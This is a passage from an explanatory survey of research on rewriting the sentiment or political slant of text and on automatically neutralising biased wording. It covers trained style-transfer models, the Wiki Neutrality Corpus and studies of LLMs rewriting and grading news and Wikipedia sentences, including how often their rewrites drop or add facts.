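where D_v is the set of sentences labelled v. The constant λ, which they set to 1, prevents division by zero and keeps rare phrases from getting extreme scores. A phrase is an attribute marker if its score is above a threshold γ, which was 15 for Yelp.

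Suppose "delicious" occurs 899 times in positive sentences and 29 times in negative ones (the counts are invented). Its score is 900/30 = 30, so it is a marker of positive sentiment. If "chicken" occurs 499 and 399 times, its score is 500/400 = 1.25, so it is content. The system would then make "The chicken was delicious" negative in three steps:

1. Delete the markers, which leaves "The chicken was".
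2. Retrieve a negative sentence whose remaining words are similar. Sentences about chicken are more likely to supply "bland" than "rude".
3. Generate a fluent sentence from the remaining words and the retrieved marker, such as "The chicken was bland".

Lowering γ deletes more words, so the user can trade content for attribute without retraining the network.

Crowd workers rated 400 outputs per dataset from 1 to 5 on grammar, preservation of content and match to the target attribute. Li and colleagues counted an output as a success if it scored at least 4 on all three. On Yelp, their best system succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 14% for the best adversarial system and 75% for human rewriters. On Amazon product reviews, the gap between their best system (29%) and human rewriters (44%) was smaller, mainly because the workers were less satisfied with the human rewrites.

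The human rewrites also support the assumption that sentiment sits in a few phrases, at least as an approximation for short reviews. On Yelp, people kept on average 61% of the words the program classed as content and changed 72% of those it classed as markers. Most of the exceptions that Li and colleagues examined were harmless, such as "charge" becoming "price".

It is weak evidence that a rewrite is true, though. In one test sentence, the reviewer's husband got a Reuben sandwich and loved it. In the negative version, the sandwich "was too dry". The program kept the husband and the sandwich but added a defect that the reviewer never mentioned.

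### Back-translation and comments to Congress

Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2018), in *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation*, introduced political slant as a task for these models. They built on an earlier finding that translating a text into another language blurs the traits that identify its author. Their system translates an English sentence into French and feeds the French to the first half of a French-to-English translator, the encoder, which turns it into a list of numbers z. Two separate decoders can then turn z back into English, one trained on Democratic text and the other on Republican text. During training, each decoder minimises

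$$L = L_{\text{recon}} + \lambda_c\, L_{\text{class}}$$

The first term penalises the model for failing to reproduce the training sentence, and the second penalises it for producing output that a classifier does not assign to the intended party. The weight λ_c was 15.

The data came from public comments on the Facebook pages of 412 members of the US Congress. Each comment is labeled with the party of the politician who received it, not the party of the person who wrote it. Filtering removed sentences that gave little indication of party, so the remaining ones were unusually partisan. The filtered training set held 270,000 sentences for each party.

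A classifier assigned 88.0% of the back-translation system's rewrites to the target party, compared with 75.8% for an adversarial system. Back-translation worked better when turning Democratic comments Republican (95.5%) than the reverse (80.6%). Eleven people were asked which system's output better kept the intent of the original while changing the political position. They preferred back-translation in 39.6% of cases and the adversarial system in 14.6%, and had no preference in 45.9%. This comparison doesn't show whether either system did well, because "no preference" included pairs in which both outputs were bad. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their outputs do not always preserve the meaning.

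In one of their examples, a commenter thanked "attorney general harris", and the Republican version thanked "senator scott". In another, a commenter thanked a politician for standing up for justice and against bigotry. The rewrite thanked the politician for standing up for the constitution and added a call to get rid of Obamacare, the health insurance law that Republicans had campaigned to repeal. A classifier would correctly label both rewrites Republican, but the first thanks a different person and the second calls for a policy that the commenter never mentioned.

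### Adding a penalty for lost content

Back-translation had no direct check on whether details survived. Tian, Hu and Yu (2018), in *Structured Content Preservation for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, added one. They assumed that nouns carry most of the content in reviews and political comments, and trained their network to minimise four penalties together:

$$L = L_{\text{res}} + \alpha L_{\text{class}} + \beta L_{\text{POS}} + \eta L_{\text{lm}}$$

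L_res penalises failure to restore the input, and L_class penalises output with the wrong attribute. L_POS measures how far the output's nouns are from the source's. A program extracts the nouns from both sentences, pairs each with its nearest counterpart by word embedding, and adds up the distances. The penalty grows if one sentence has more nouns than the other. L_lm penalises output to which a language model, given the source's nouns and the target attribute, assigns low probability. The weights α, β and η were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5.

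To make the restaurant review "the menudo here is perfect" negative, back-translation produced "the fare is horrible", while the new model kept the name of the dish and produced "the menudo here is nasty". Human judges compared the two systems on 100 reviews. They preferred the new model in 56 cases and back-translation in 4, and rated the rest equal.

For political slant, Tian and colleagues reported only automatic scores, on the same comments to members of Congress:

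| System | Outputs classified as the target party | BLEU against the source | Noun distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 86.5% | 7.4 | 7.30 |
| A 2017 model with no content penalty | 90.7% | 47.5 | 3.52 |
| Tian and colleagues | 92.4% | 56.6 | 2.84 |

Prabhumoye and colleagues had already trained the 2017 model in the middle row on their political data and measured a transfer accuracy of 51%, which is close to guessing. Another team got 91% from the same design, so the middle row is uncertain, and small differences between the scores of rival systems mean little.

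Tian and colleagues' model had a lower BLEU score for slant than for sentiment (56.6 against 63.3), which they attributed to politicians' names. A name such as Donald Trump predicts the party label, so the classifier penalty pushes the model to replace it with a name from the other party, while the noun penalty pushes the model to keep it. The result is a compromise between the two.

This conflict comes from the labels. If a comment is labeled with the party of the politician it addresses, the politician's name is the best evidence for the label, and swapping names is the most efficient way to change the label. The classifier can't distinguish a comment with a new slant from one addressed to a different politician.

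A noun penalty can protect names, but it doesn't prevent changes to other words that alter the meaning. In the earlier example, a model could make the council vote "to expand its funding of the Harbour Street shelter" instead of "to end" it without changing any nouns.

### Flipping the bias of headlines

News contains less partisan wording for a model to work with than Facebook comments do. For *Learning to Flip the Bias of News Headlines*, Chen, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) collected 6,447 articles through AllSides, a website that groups coverage of the same event by the outlet's political leaning. From these they drew 2,196 pairs of headlines, each with one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet.

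They first measured which words distinguish right-leaning from left-leaning news by dividing each word's frequency in the first by its frequency in the second. They did the same for positive and negative Yelp reviews. "Excellent" was 220 times as frequent in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the news, "tragedy" and "victorious" were almost equally frequent on both sides, and many of the words that best distinguished the sides were names, such as "Chad", "Maduro" and "N.S.A". The two sides use much the same vocabulary to praise and condemn different people and institutions.

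In a second test, Chen and colleagues measured how much text a classifier needs to recognise an article's political side. Its accuracy was 94% on whole articles, 82% on ten-sentence passages and 76% on single sentences. Some of this accuracy came from recognising the style of particular outlets. After the researchers balanced the outlets, accuracy on single sentences fell to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the slant in news is therefore spread over several sentences or lies in the choice of what to report.

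The same finding explains why Delete, Retrieve, Generate failed on headlines. It needs phrases that are much more common on one side, and the news offered few apart from names. When Chen and colleagues tried it, the output was mostly repeated words. An adversarial network trained on headlines and sentences from the articles did better. Three editing experts rated 200 of its headlines:

- 73 were understandable.
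- 127 still reported the same event.
- 83 reported the same event with the opposite bias.

At least ten of the 83 successes must therefore have been headlines that the experts did not rate as understandable. The experts also agreed only weakly about bias, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. But the task is hard for people too. Judges found that only 57 of 100 pairs of real headlines from opposite sides described the same event with opposite bias.

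The experts rated one false headline as a success. In the original, Senator John McCain urged Republicans not to filibuster a gun-control measure. The network rewrote this as "John McCain has elected to avoid gun control", and the experts judged that it described the same event with the bias flipped. Chen and colleagues use the example to distinguish flipping bias from changing facts. They argue that outlets often express bias by stressing some facts and hiding others, and that no model can supply the hidden facts from the headline alone.

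### Reframing a sentence

Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects and judgements stand out. A newspaper can frame an immigration bill as a matter of cost, law or crime. In *Controlled Neural Sentence-Level Reframing of News Articles*, Chen, Stein and colleagues (2021) tried to change the frame of one sentence in an article while keeping the passage coherent. They used US news stories in which people had marked the frames. The stories covered five disputed topics, including gun control and same-sex marriage.

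One method treats the task as filling in a blank. The program removes the middle of three consecutive sentences, and a network trained on a particular frame, such as the economic one, writes a replacement that fits between the other two. In some versions the network also receives the names that occurred in the missing sentence. It never receives the sentence itself, so it writes the replacement without access to the original claim.

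Five crowd workers rated each rewrite from 0 to 2. When the frame had to change, the best version overall scored 1.68 for coherence, 1.64 for staying on topic and 1.60 for showing the requested frame. GPT-2, an older language model, scored 1.59, 1.55 and 1.58, although its output often made little sense. Chen and colleagues suggest that the workers may not have been critical enough. In a stricter pilot study, two of the researchers rated the rewrites and found a clear trade-off between framing and coherence. The version with the best framing scored 0.89 for framing and 0.50 for coherence, while the most coherent version scored 0.57 for framing and 1.35 for coherence.

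None of the questions covered whether the new sentence kept the old one's claim, and often it didn't. One passage said that interracial marriage now has strong public support. The most coherent version replaced this with a statement about the legal status of same-sex marriage and attributed it to "a new study". Another rewrite invented a quotation from "Sen. John McCain, D-N.Y.", although McCain was a Republican from Arizona. Chen and colleagues didn't consider the model ready for use and recommended labelling its output as machine-written.

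### Rewriting whole articles

Liu, Jia and Vosoughi (2021), in *A Transformer-based Framework for Neutralizing and Reversing the Political Polarity of News*, extended the task from headlines to full articles. They hoped to weaken echo chambers by presenting the same content in wording that each side would accept. They gathered about 365,000 articles and used Pew Research Center surveys of each outlet's audience to label them.

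Their system first uses a classifier to predict whether the article is liberal, neutral or conservative. It then scores each sentence by how much its words contributed to that prediction, and rewrites only the sentences that score above a threshold the user sets. Leaving the other sentences unchanged is the system's most reliable protection for the facts.

The rewriting network minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

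$$L = 0.1\,L_1 + 0.5\,L_2 + 0.4\,L_3$$

L₁ rewards fluency by making the network restore sentences with scrambled word order. L₃ penalises output with the wrong political label. L₂ is meant to preserve content. The network turns a liberal sentence conservative and then liberal again, and is penalised if the result differs from the original. But the result can match the original even when the conservative version is false. A network that always changed "Harris" to "Scott" in the first step and "Scott" to "Harris" in the second would not be penalised for it.

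An independent classifier gave these success rates:

| Change | Headlines | Article text |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal to conservative | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| Conservative to liberal | 52.8% | 57.7% |
| Liberal to neutral | 58.8% | 53.1% |
| Conservative to neutral | 61.2% | 42.5% |

The system's main results were better than those of earlier systems, including the one by Chen and Wachsmuth's team. Liu and colleagues report that human evaluators found it neutralised or reversed the slant without making the text harder to read. *Political Depolarization of News Articles Using Attribute-aware Word Embeddings* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a related project, reports more detailed ratings from 161 people who judged a system that replaces partisan wording with neutral expressions. The system automatically depolarised 78.3% of paragraphs, and 81.2% of the testers agreed that it had preserved the content.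 But as in the tests of word swaps, readers who judge a whole text can miss one altered fact.

In one printed sample from the April 2021 system, President Trump accuses the FBI and the Justice Department of "Favoring Democrats", which the conservative version changes to "bias against Republicans". This is a fair rewrite because each phrase roughly implies the other in a two-party dispute. In a second sample, the Senate "approves" a budget, and the neutral version adds "narrowly", a claim about the vote count that the source headline doesn't make. A third headline mentions a path to citizenship for Dreamers, immigrants who came to the US as children. The neutral version leaves it out and keeps only the concessions that Trump wanted from Democrats.

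Liu and colleagues state that their framework changes only how an article expresses its content. They add that the underlying message may still change, since it may depend on wording the author chose carefully.

### Can a model lift the slant off a sentence?

Most of these systems are built on the assumption that sentiment and slant are matters of style, separate from content. Li and colleagues locate that style in particular phrases, though they accept that it can't be separated so cleanly from content in some tasks. Prabhumoye and colleagues defend a looser version of this view. They concede that literal meaning usually changes, and ask only that the rewrite still do what the writer intended. Changing "salad" to "chicken" does no harm in a complaint about a restaurant's service, but in an order it would bring the wrong dish.

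Tian and colleagues, by contrast, hold that content and style are "deeply fused in every sentence". Prabhumoye and colleagues largely agree when it comes to sentiment. They say that separating a sentence's sentiment from what it asserts is particularly hard, if not impossible, and they consider sentiment a poor test case for style transfer.

Slant is the harder case, and the paper's central example can be read as either keeping the meaning or changing it. A commenter writes "i thank you, rep. visclosky" to a Democratic member of the House, and the Republican version is "i'm praying for you sir". Both comments can be seen as offering a politician support, each in the idiom of a different community, so a reader who looks at intent can say the meaning survived. A reader who looks at content can reply that the second comment drops the thanks and adds that the writer prays. Even the Democratic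 decoder, which had no slant to change, produced "i thank you, senator visclosky", which gives him the wrong office.

Troiano and colleagues sort the field's methods by how they separate style from content. Some remove the words that mark the style, some try to strip the style from the network's internal numbers, and some attempt no separation. The last group avoids an assumption about how networks store meaning, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the output may still differ in meaning from the input. Troiano and colleagues consider it an open question whether every style can be transferred.

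Three real headlines quoted by Liu, Jia and Vosoughi suggest that each view is right about part of the problem. All three report the same immigration raids in Mississippi. The US broadcaster NPR wrote of "nearly 700 people", CBS of "hundreds of undocumented workers", and the conservative site Breitbart of "680 illegal aliens" in the largest single-state raid in US history. An editor could swap "illegal aliens" and "undocumented workers" and still refer to the same people, although many readers would dispute what each term implies about them. The record size of the raid, by contrast, is a fact that only Breitbart chose to mention. A model can remove it only by deleting information, or add it to the other headlines only by using information they don't contain.

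A rewriter can remove some slant by replacing one label with another, though the original label's connotation is lost. Removing slant that comes from the choice of facts or the writer's judgment requires changing the content too. The tests on AllSides articles suggest that much of the slant in news comes from these two sources.

### From trained systems to prompts

An LLM needs no labelled collection of text for each new attribute. The user describes the change in words and can list what must stay the same, such as names, figures and quotations. This removes the source of the strangest errors above. A model trained to imitate comments addressed to Republicans learns that such comments mention Senator Scott, whereas a user can ask an LLM for a conservative tone and forbid it to change any names. Fluency is also no longer a serious obstacle.

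Accuracy is still a problem, as the altered quotations in the 2026 study of fake-news detectors showed. Such errors have also become harder to spot, because an altered quotation in fluent prose is less obviously wrong than a phrase like "A good, friendly food".

Some researchers still train specialised models. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints*, criticise the 2021 article rewriter for treating "centre" outlets as neutral, since a centrist outlet can be biased too. Their own model, NeutraSum, reads a left, a centre and a right article about one event and writes a single summary. One of its training penalties is

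$$L_{\text{ED}} = \big|\,\mathrm{sim}(h_L, h_S) - \mathrm{sim}(h_R, h_S)\,\big|$$

where h_S, h_L and h_R are embeddings of the summary, of left-leaning text and of right-leaning text. The penalty is zero when the summary is equally similar to both sides. A second penalty pulls the summary towards neutral ones written by experts.

An LLM picked out the words in each summary that revealed an attitude, and a dictionary was used to score their emotional force. On valence, where lower means less emotional wording, the source articles scored 3.78, NeutraSum 2.88 and the experts' summaries 2.34. But an earlier model without the new penalties had already reached 2.89, so most of the improvement came from summarising several articles at once.

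Combining sources can also link facts that no source links, an error that a sentence rewriter can't make. In one printed example, the right-leaning article says that President Biden cancelled a trip to Chicago amid stalled negotiations over infrastructure legislation. The centre article describes a partisan divide over federal funding and the debt ceiling, and doesn't mention the trip. NeutraSum's summary says that Biden cancelled the trip amid the divide over funding and the debt ceiling. Every phrase comes from one of the sources and none is partisan, but in the printed excerpts no source connects the trip to that dispute.

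## How does automatic bias neutralisation work, and how well?

Neutralisation models can learn from paired sentences, because Wikipedia's volunteers constantly rewrite one another's prose and the site keeps the old versions. Many of these edits cite the encyclopedia's neutral point of view policy, which Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, quote at length. Its main principles for editors are:

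- Don't state opinions as facts. Attribute them to whoever holds them.
- Don't state seriously contested claims as facts.
- Don't state facts as opinions. An article should say that the sky is blue, not that some source believes it is.
- Prefer nonjudgmental language.
- Reflect how much support each view has, without giving a fringe view false parity.

Only the advice on nonjudgmental language is purely about wording. The rest requires an editor to know which claims are true, contested or widely held, and a single sentence seldom contains that information.

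### The Wiki Neutrality Corpus

Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, turned these edits into training data. They searched Wikipedia's history from 2004 to 2019 for revisions whose authors gave neutrality as the reason, and collected 423,823. They then discarded revisions that:

- changed more than one sentence
- changed fewer than four characters, or more than half of the words
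- consisted mostly of proper nouns
- corrected spelling or grammar
- added references or links
- changed tables, punctuation or other elements outside the prose

A program matched each old sentence to its new version by BLEU score, and the researchers dropped pairs whose lengths differed too much. That left 181,496 pairs, with an average of about four revised words per pair. They also kept 385,639 unedited sentences that stood next to edited ones as examples of neutral text.

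The filters make the data cleaner, but they also remove edits that added a reference. Editors often neutralise a contested claim by attributing it and citing a source, so a model trained on the corpus mostly gets examples of rewording.

Pryzant and colleagues labelled 500 pairs by hand to estimate how common three kinds of bias are. Framing bias is the use of subjective words tied to a point of view. Epistemological bias is wording that makes a claim sound more or less believable, often through a presupposition. Demographic bias is a presupposition about a gender, race or other group. They classed 5.6% of the pairs as noise.

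| Type | Share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 57.7% | Most of the gameplay is pilfered from DDR. | Most of the gameplay is based on DDR. |
| Epistemological | 25.0% | He started writing books revealing a vast world conspiracy | He started writing books alleging a vast world conspiracy |
| Demographic | 11.7% | A lead programmer usually spends his career … | Lead programmers often spend their careers … |

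All three edits change what the sentence claims. Replacing "pilfered" with "based on" removes an accusation of theft against the game's designers. "Revealing" presupposes that the conspiracy exists. In the sentence about programmers, the editor removed the assumption that they are men but also weakened "usually" to "often".

Whether "alleging" is an improvement depends on the facts. If the books had uncovered a real fraud, "alleging" would present a fact as an opinion, which the policy also forbids. Pryzant and colleagues accept this and suggest adding fact-checking so that a future system could recognise when a presupposition is true.

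### A detector and an editor

Pryzant and colleagues trained their models on the simplest part of the corpus, about 55,000 pairs in which the editor changed or deleted a single word. Their main model has two stages. A detector first estimates the probability pᵢ that the i-th word is biased:

$$p_i = \sigma(\beta + \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{b}_i + \mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{e}_i)$$

Here **b**ᵢ is a list of numbers from BERT, an older language model that represents each word in its context. **e**ᵢ encodes whether the word appears on expert lists of hedges, subjective words and factive verbs, which presuppose that what follows is true. The weights **w** and **u** and the constant β are learned in training, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. During training, the correct answer is 1 for a word the Wikipedia editor changed or deleted and 0 for every other word. The detector also receives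 the article's topic, because neutrality edits are most common in subjects such as history, politics and sport.

The second stage is an encoder and decoder like those in a translation program. The encoder turns each word into a hidden state **h**ᵢ, another list of numbers, and the detector's verdict then modifies that state:

$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + p_i \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

The vector **v** is the same for every word, and the model learns it during training. Suppose the detector gives "revealing" a probability of 0.9 and "books" 0.02. The state for "revealing" then contains a lot of **v**, and the state for "books" almost none. The decoder learns to rewrite words whose states contain a lot of **v** and to copy the others.

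A user can also set pᵢ by hand to choose which word the model changes. When Pryzant and colleagues tried this, two of the rewrites sounded calmer because the model had removed information about what happened. Selecting "massacre" changed "the Lapa massacre" to "the Lapa incident", and selecting "scandal" changed "amid Russia scandal" to "amid Russia".

The biased sentence s and its neutral version t share nearly all their words, so a model could score well in training by copying everything. To discourage this, Pryzant and colleagues gave extra weight to the words that the editor had introduced:

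$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i \log P(t_i \mid s, t_{<i}) + c, \qquad \lambda_i = \begin{cases} 1.3 & \text{if } t_i \text{ is not in } s \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

P is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next word, and c is a penalty for repetition. A mistake on "alleging" therefore counts 30% more than the same mistake on "books". The extra weight has no effect if the editor only deleted a word, because the neutral version then contains no new words.

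They also built a one-stage model, in which BERT feeds the decoder directly. It is easier to train, but users can't see or adjust its judgement of individual words.

### How closely the models match Wikipedia's editors

On 1,000 test sentences, the two-stage model reproduced the editor's version exactly in 45.8% of cases and the one-stage model in 44.9%, compared with 14.5% for Delete, Retrieve, Generate and 9.9% for back-translation. But a much cruder method, deleting the word the detector scores as most biased, reached 38.2%. Much of the models' success therefore probably comes from deletions, and finding a good replacement is harder. Pryzant and colleagues noticed that their models tended to remove words instead of replacing them.

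Exact match is a harsh test, because a sentence can have several neutral versions. The researchers examined 50 of the mismatches and judged that about 40% had neutralised the sentence in another way. If that small sample is typical, roughly two-thirds of all outputs were acceptable neutralisations. In most of the remaining mismatches, the model hadn't changed anything.

Crowdworkers who had passed a test on recognising bias compared each original with its rewrite, without knowing which was which. They rated the change in bias from −2 to 2, where negative numbers mean less bias, and the change in meaning from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different).

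| Rewritten by | Change in bias | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | −0.467 | 0.996 |
| One-stage model | −0.423 | 0.758 |
| Wikipedia editors | −0.551 | 1.128 |

The human editors removed the most bias, but they also changed the meaning more than either model did. The raters agreed only moderately about bias and less about meaning, so small gaps between these averages may not matter. Still, a developer who selected only for unchanged meaning would choose either model over the editors it is supposed to imitate. Changing the meaning more doesn't guarantee more neutral text either. The version of Delete, Retrieve, Generate in this test changed the meaning more than the editors did (1.294) and removed less bias (−0.456).

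Pryzant and colleagues also ran both models on headlines from partisan news sites, passages from political books and speeches by Donald Trump. The two-stage model reduced perceived bias in all three. The one-stage model clearly reduced it only in headlines, but it changed the meaning less in all three. Some of the edits are hard to defend as neutral. For example, both models changed "Activists have filed a lawsuit" to say that critics filed it, which is no fairer to the plaintiffs.

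### What language models do with the same policy

An LLM doesn't need this training, because a user can paste the policy into the prompt. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested how well that works on sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, including ones with longer edits. They used GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium, all now several generations old.

In the first experiment, the models classified sentences as biased or unbiased. Half of the sentences were biased originals and half were editors' corrected versions. The best accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the text of the policy made no significant difference for any model. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 labelled 83% of the sentences biased, while Mistral-Medium missed bias more often than it falsely reported it.

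The models relied heavily on individual loaded words. For example, one sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 labelled it biased for stating an opinion as fact, but the sentence attributed the opinion to the advertisement, as the policy recommends. A neutraliser that acted on this label could remove the insult and leave readers unaware of what the advertisement had said.

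People already suspect that a sentence is biased when they ask for a rewrite, so Ashkinaze and colleagues next gave GPT-4 200 sentences that Wikipedia's editors had corrected. If A is the set of words GPT-4 removed and B the set the human editor removed, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

On average, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed (recall), but only 37% of the words it removed were words the editors had removed too (precision). Leaving aside common words such as "the", GPT-4 removed 5.8 words per sentence and added 8.0, while the editors removed 2.4 and added 1.4. With the simpler of two prompts, an instruction to change only what was necessary raised precision from 37% to 47% but lowered recall from 77% to 67%.

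Many of the extra changes were harmless corrections of grammar or style, but some changed what the text said. One sentence said that residents of Java "unfortunately" rarely used a certain language because they thought it out of date. The editor removed "unfortunately". One of GPT-4's versions also changed "rarely" to "less commonly" and replaced the residents' reason with a vague reference to "changes in linguistic preferences". In another case, the editor deleted "noted" before a photographer's name, but GPT-4 added the more flattering claim that he was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography".

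GPT-4's edit was sometimes better than the Wikipedia editor's. According to one text, a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", a stronger medical claim, whereas GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in another.

### Why readers and editors disagree

Ashkinaze and colleagues showed 147 American crowdworkers pairs of rewrites, one by a Wikipedia editor and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. The crowdworkers judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time, even though GPT-4's edits differed greatly from those of the expert editors.

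The polish of the LLMs' writing may be part of the explanation. Companies train LLMs on human ratings to write text that people like, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that this training, along with the corrected grammar, influenced the judgements of neutrality. The readers also saw only the sentences, so they could judge whether "claims to treat" sounded impartial but could not check it against what the article's sources said about the clinic.

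The editors' versions are also an imperfect standard. Each one records a single volunteer's decision, and other editors might have objected. But an editor can also know things that an outsider doesn't. Ashkinaze and colleagues credit GPT-4 for removing the word "gimmick", which the editor had kept, from a sentence about a wrestler. In professional wrestling, a gimmick is a performer's character, so the editor may have been right to leave it.

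Lay readers can judge reasonably well whether a text sounds neutral, which matters to a publisher worried about its reputation. But their preference for a rewrite is not evidence that the sources still support it. Someone with access to those sources has to check that, and every unnecessary change gives them more to check. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that this work would fall to Wikipedia's volunteers, who may also resent extensive rewrites of their prose.

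Some of those volunteers already use LLMs to neutralise text, according to research cited in *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026). Quaremba and colleagues tested programs that try to detect machine-written text, using passages that LLMs had neutralised and text from other typical Wikipedia tasks. Average accuracy was 10–40% lower than in earlier tests, where the models had written freely. Editors therefore can't rely on these programs to find the passages that need checking.

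### Turning the policy into rules

Newer models do better when given the policy in a more usable form. *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) collected 107 sentences from the Wikipedia noticeboard where editors argue about neutrality. An LLM converted the policy, about 15,000 words long, into 119 rules, each with a condition and an action. For example, if a sentence makes an evaluative judgement in the author's own voice, the action is to use a neutral term, or to attribute the judgement if the text names a source.

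DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese LLM, checked each sentence against every rule separately. A model then rewrote the sentence, making only the changes called for by the rules that applied. An LLM judged whether the rewrite had fixed the problem and scored from 1 to 5 how well it preserved the facts.

| Rewriting model | Guidance | Problems fixed | Content preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | None | 32.7% | 4.70 |
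| DeepSeek-V4 | All rules | 63.5% | 4.24 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Applicable rules | 68.2% | 4.13 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | None | 6.5% | 4.94 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | All rules | 62.6% | 3.99 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | Applicable rules | 64.5% | 3.70 |

The rules roughly doubled DeepSeek-V4's success rate. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the policy barely helped models detect bias, because here the editors had already identified the problem sentences. But each gain in neutrality came with a loss of content. Without guidance, Qwen3 preserved content almost perfectly but fixed almost none of the problems, presumably because it barely edited the sentences. Even the best method left nearly a third of the problems unfixed.

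Two people checked the LLM's grading on 40 cases, and their ratings put the main methods in the same order. This agreement supports the comparison between methods more than the exact percentages.

### When news editors do the grading

Editorial rules on bias differ between news organisations, and news writers are entitled to their own style. In *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing*, Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues (2024) worked with journalists from organisations including Deutsche Welle and ABC News to define five criteria that a news editor would want a rewrite to meet. The rewrite should be unbiased and grammatical, and should preserve the facts, the meaning and the author's style.

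The researchers took 50 sentences from American news articles that media experts had labelled as biased. They told three LLMs to rewrite the sentences, removing subjective language without changing the meaning. T5, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, also rewrote them. Two experienced news editors graded the results from 1 to 3, checking facts where necessary. The table gives the share of rewrites that received the top grade.

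| Criterion | T5 | Llama 2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 34% | 86% | 84% | 62% |
| Facts all present | 78% | 16% | 38% | 24% |
| Meaning preserved | 82% | 26% | 32% | 26% |
| Grammatical | 46% | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| Author's style preserved | 78% | 10% | 2% | 8% |

T5 kept most of the facts but also much of the bias. The LLMs removed more of the bias, but most of their rewrites omitted some facts. These are 2023 models, so the percentages are out of date, though the results for DeepSeek-V4 suggest that the trade-off remains.

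One sentence reported that President Trump had given states and local governments the right to reject refugees, but that most of them, according to two former officials, had "blind-sided the administration by opting in". GPT-4 changed the last part to say that most state and local officials "have chosen to accept refugees". "Blind-sided" is loaded, but it also conveys that the administration didn't expect this outcome. The rewrite still cites the two former officials but omits the administration's surprise, which was arguably the news.

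Llama 2 made the opposite kind of error and added information. It changed "Wilkens" to "Judge Wilkens". The title was correct but wasn't in the text, so the model had probably memorised it. An editor can't assume that other additions will be correct.

GPT-4 also toned down sentences that weren't biased against anyone. Where a writer said that someone carrying a gun has "the ultimate power of force", GPT-4 substituted "a significant level of potential force", which, in an opinion piece, changes the author's argument.

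### When software does the grading

Hiring editors to grade every rewrite is slow and expensive, so developers often use a model instead. Schlicht and colleagues asked the three LLMs to apply the same five criteria and compared their grades with the news editors'. Agreement ranged from −0.05 to 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The models tended to give top marks for preserving facts, where the editors had given low grades.

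Software also underestimates the bias that remains in rewritten text. *Neutralizing the Narrative* (Kuo, Chu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini both to find and to rewrite biased paragraphs in American crime reporting. On the original paragraphs, the model's scores matched those of the majority of human raters 92.5% of the time, which was as good as or better than five other models. Agreement fell once GPT-4o mini had rewritten the text. With the most thorough of three prompts, it rated 86.4% of the paragraphs that had been extremely biased as free of bias, while human raters judged only 44.8% to be so. For moderately biased paragraphs, the figures were 90.0% and 56.4%.

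A likely reason is that the model removes the cues it recognises as bias and can't detect the bias that remains. A detector that works well on ordinary news text may therefore fail on neutralised text, especially when the same model did the neutralising. The 2026 study *Can AI Debias the News?* similarly found that LLMs systematically overestimate how well their own debiasing works on readers.

In their more thorough prompts, Kuo and colleagues also told the model to replace biased quotations with neutral paraphrases rather than alter the quoted words. This avoids putting invented words between quotation marks, but it can also protect the speaker. If a police chief calls protesters "animals", writing only that the chief criticised them hides the most newsworthy part of the statement. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that the publisher may not have chosen such language, and describe the tool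 as one for readers who are sensitive to biased language in general. That purpose is reasonable for a browser extension but would be a poor fit for a newspaper's own copy.

Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2026), in *AutoJourn*, present a system that relies on automatic scoring entirely. It takes a discussion from the website Reddit, extracts the opposing views, and writes a news article. A detector then highlights biased sentences, and a model trained on the Wiki Neutrality Corpus offers a replacement for each. If that model doesn't neutralise a sentence sufficiently, a GPT model tries instead. Ghosh and colleagues report "bias reduction" of 84.7% for the trained model alone and 91.5% with the GPT model as backup. If d(x) is the probability of bias that the detector assigns to a sentence x, and y is the rewrite, the measure is

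$$\text{bias reduction} = \frac{d(x) - d(y)}{d(x)}$$

A fall from 0.80 to 0.08, for example, is a reduction of 90%. This figure measures how far the detector's score fell, not how much of the bias a reader would say had gone. The results from Kuo and colleagues give good reason to expect the two to differ. Ghosh and colleagues checked content only by word overlap with neutral reference sentences, and report no human ratings of the rewrites.

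Their sample report contains three rewrites. One changes "these contentious dynamics" to "these dynamics", which removes the information that there was a dispute. Another sensibly replaces a "poignant example of the complexities" of trade agreements with a plain statement that the example illustrates those complexities. The third only drops "careful" from "a careful blend of diplomacy" and puts "US-China" in lower case. The detector had given the original version of this third sentence a 67% probability of bias, although the sentence was only about the need for diplomacy and foresight in relations between the countries.

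### Writing one neutral account from several

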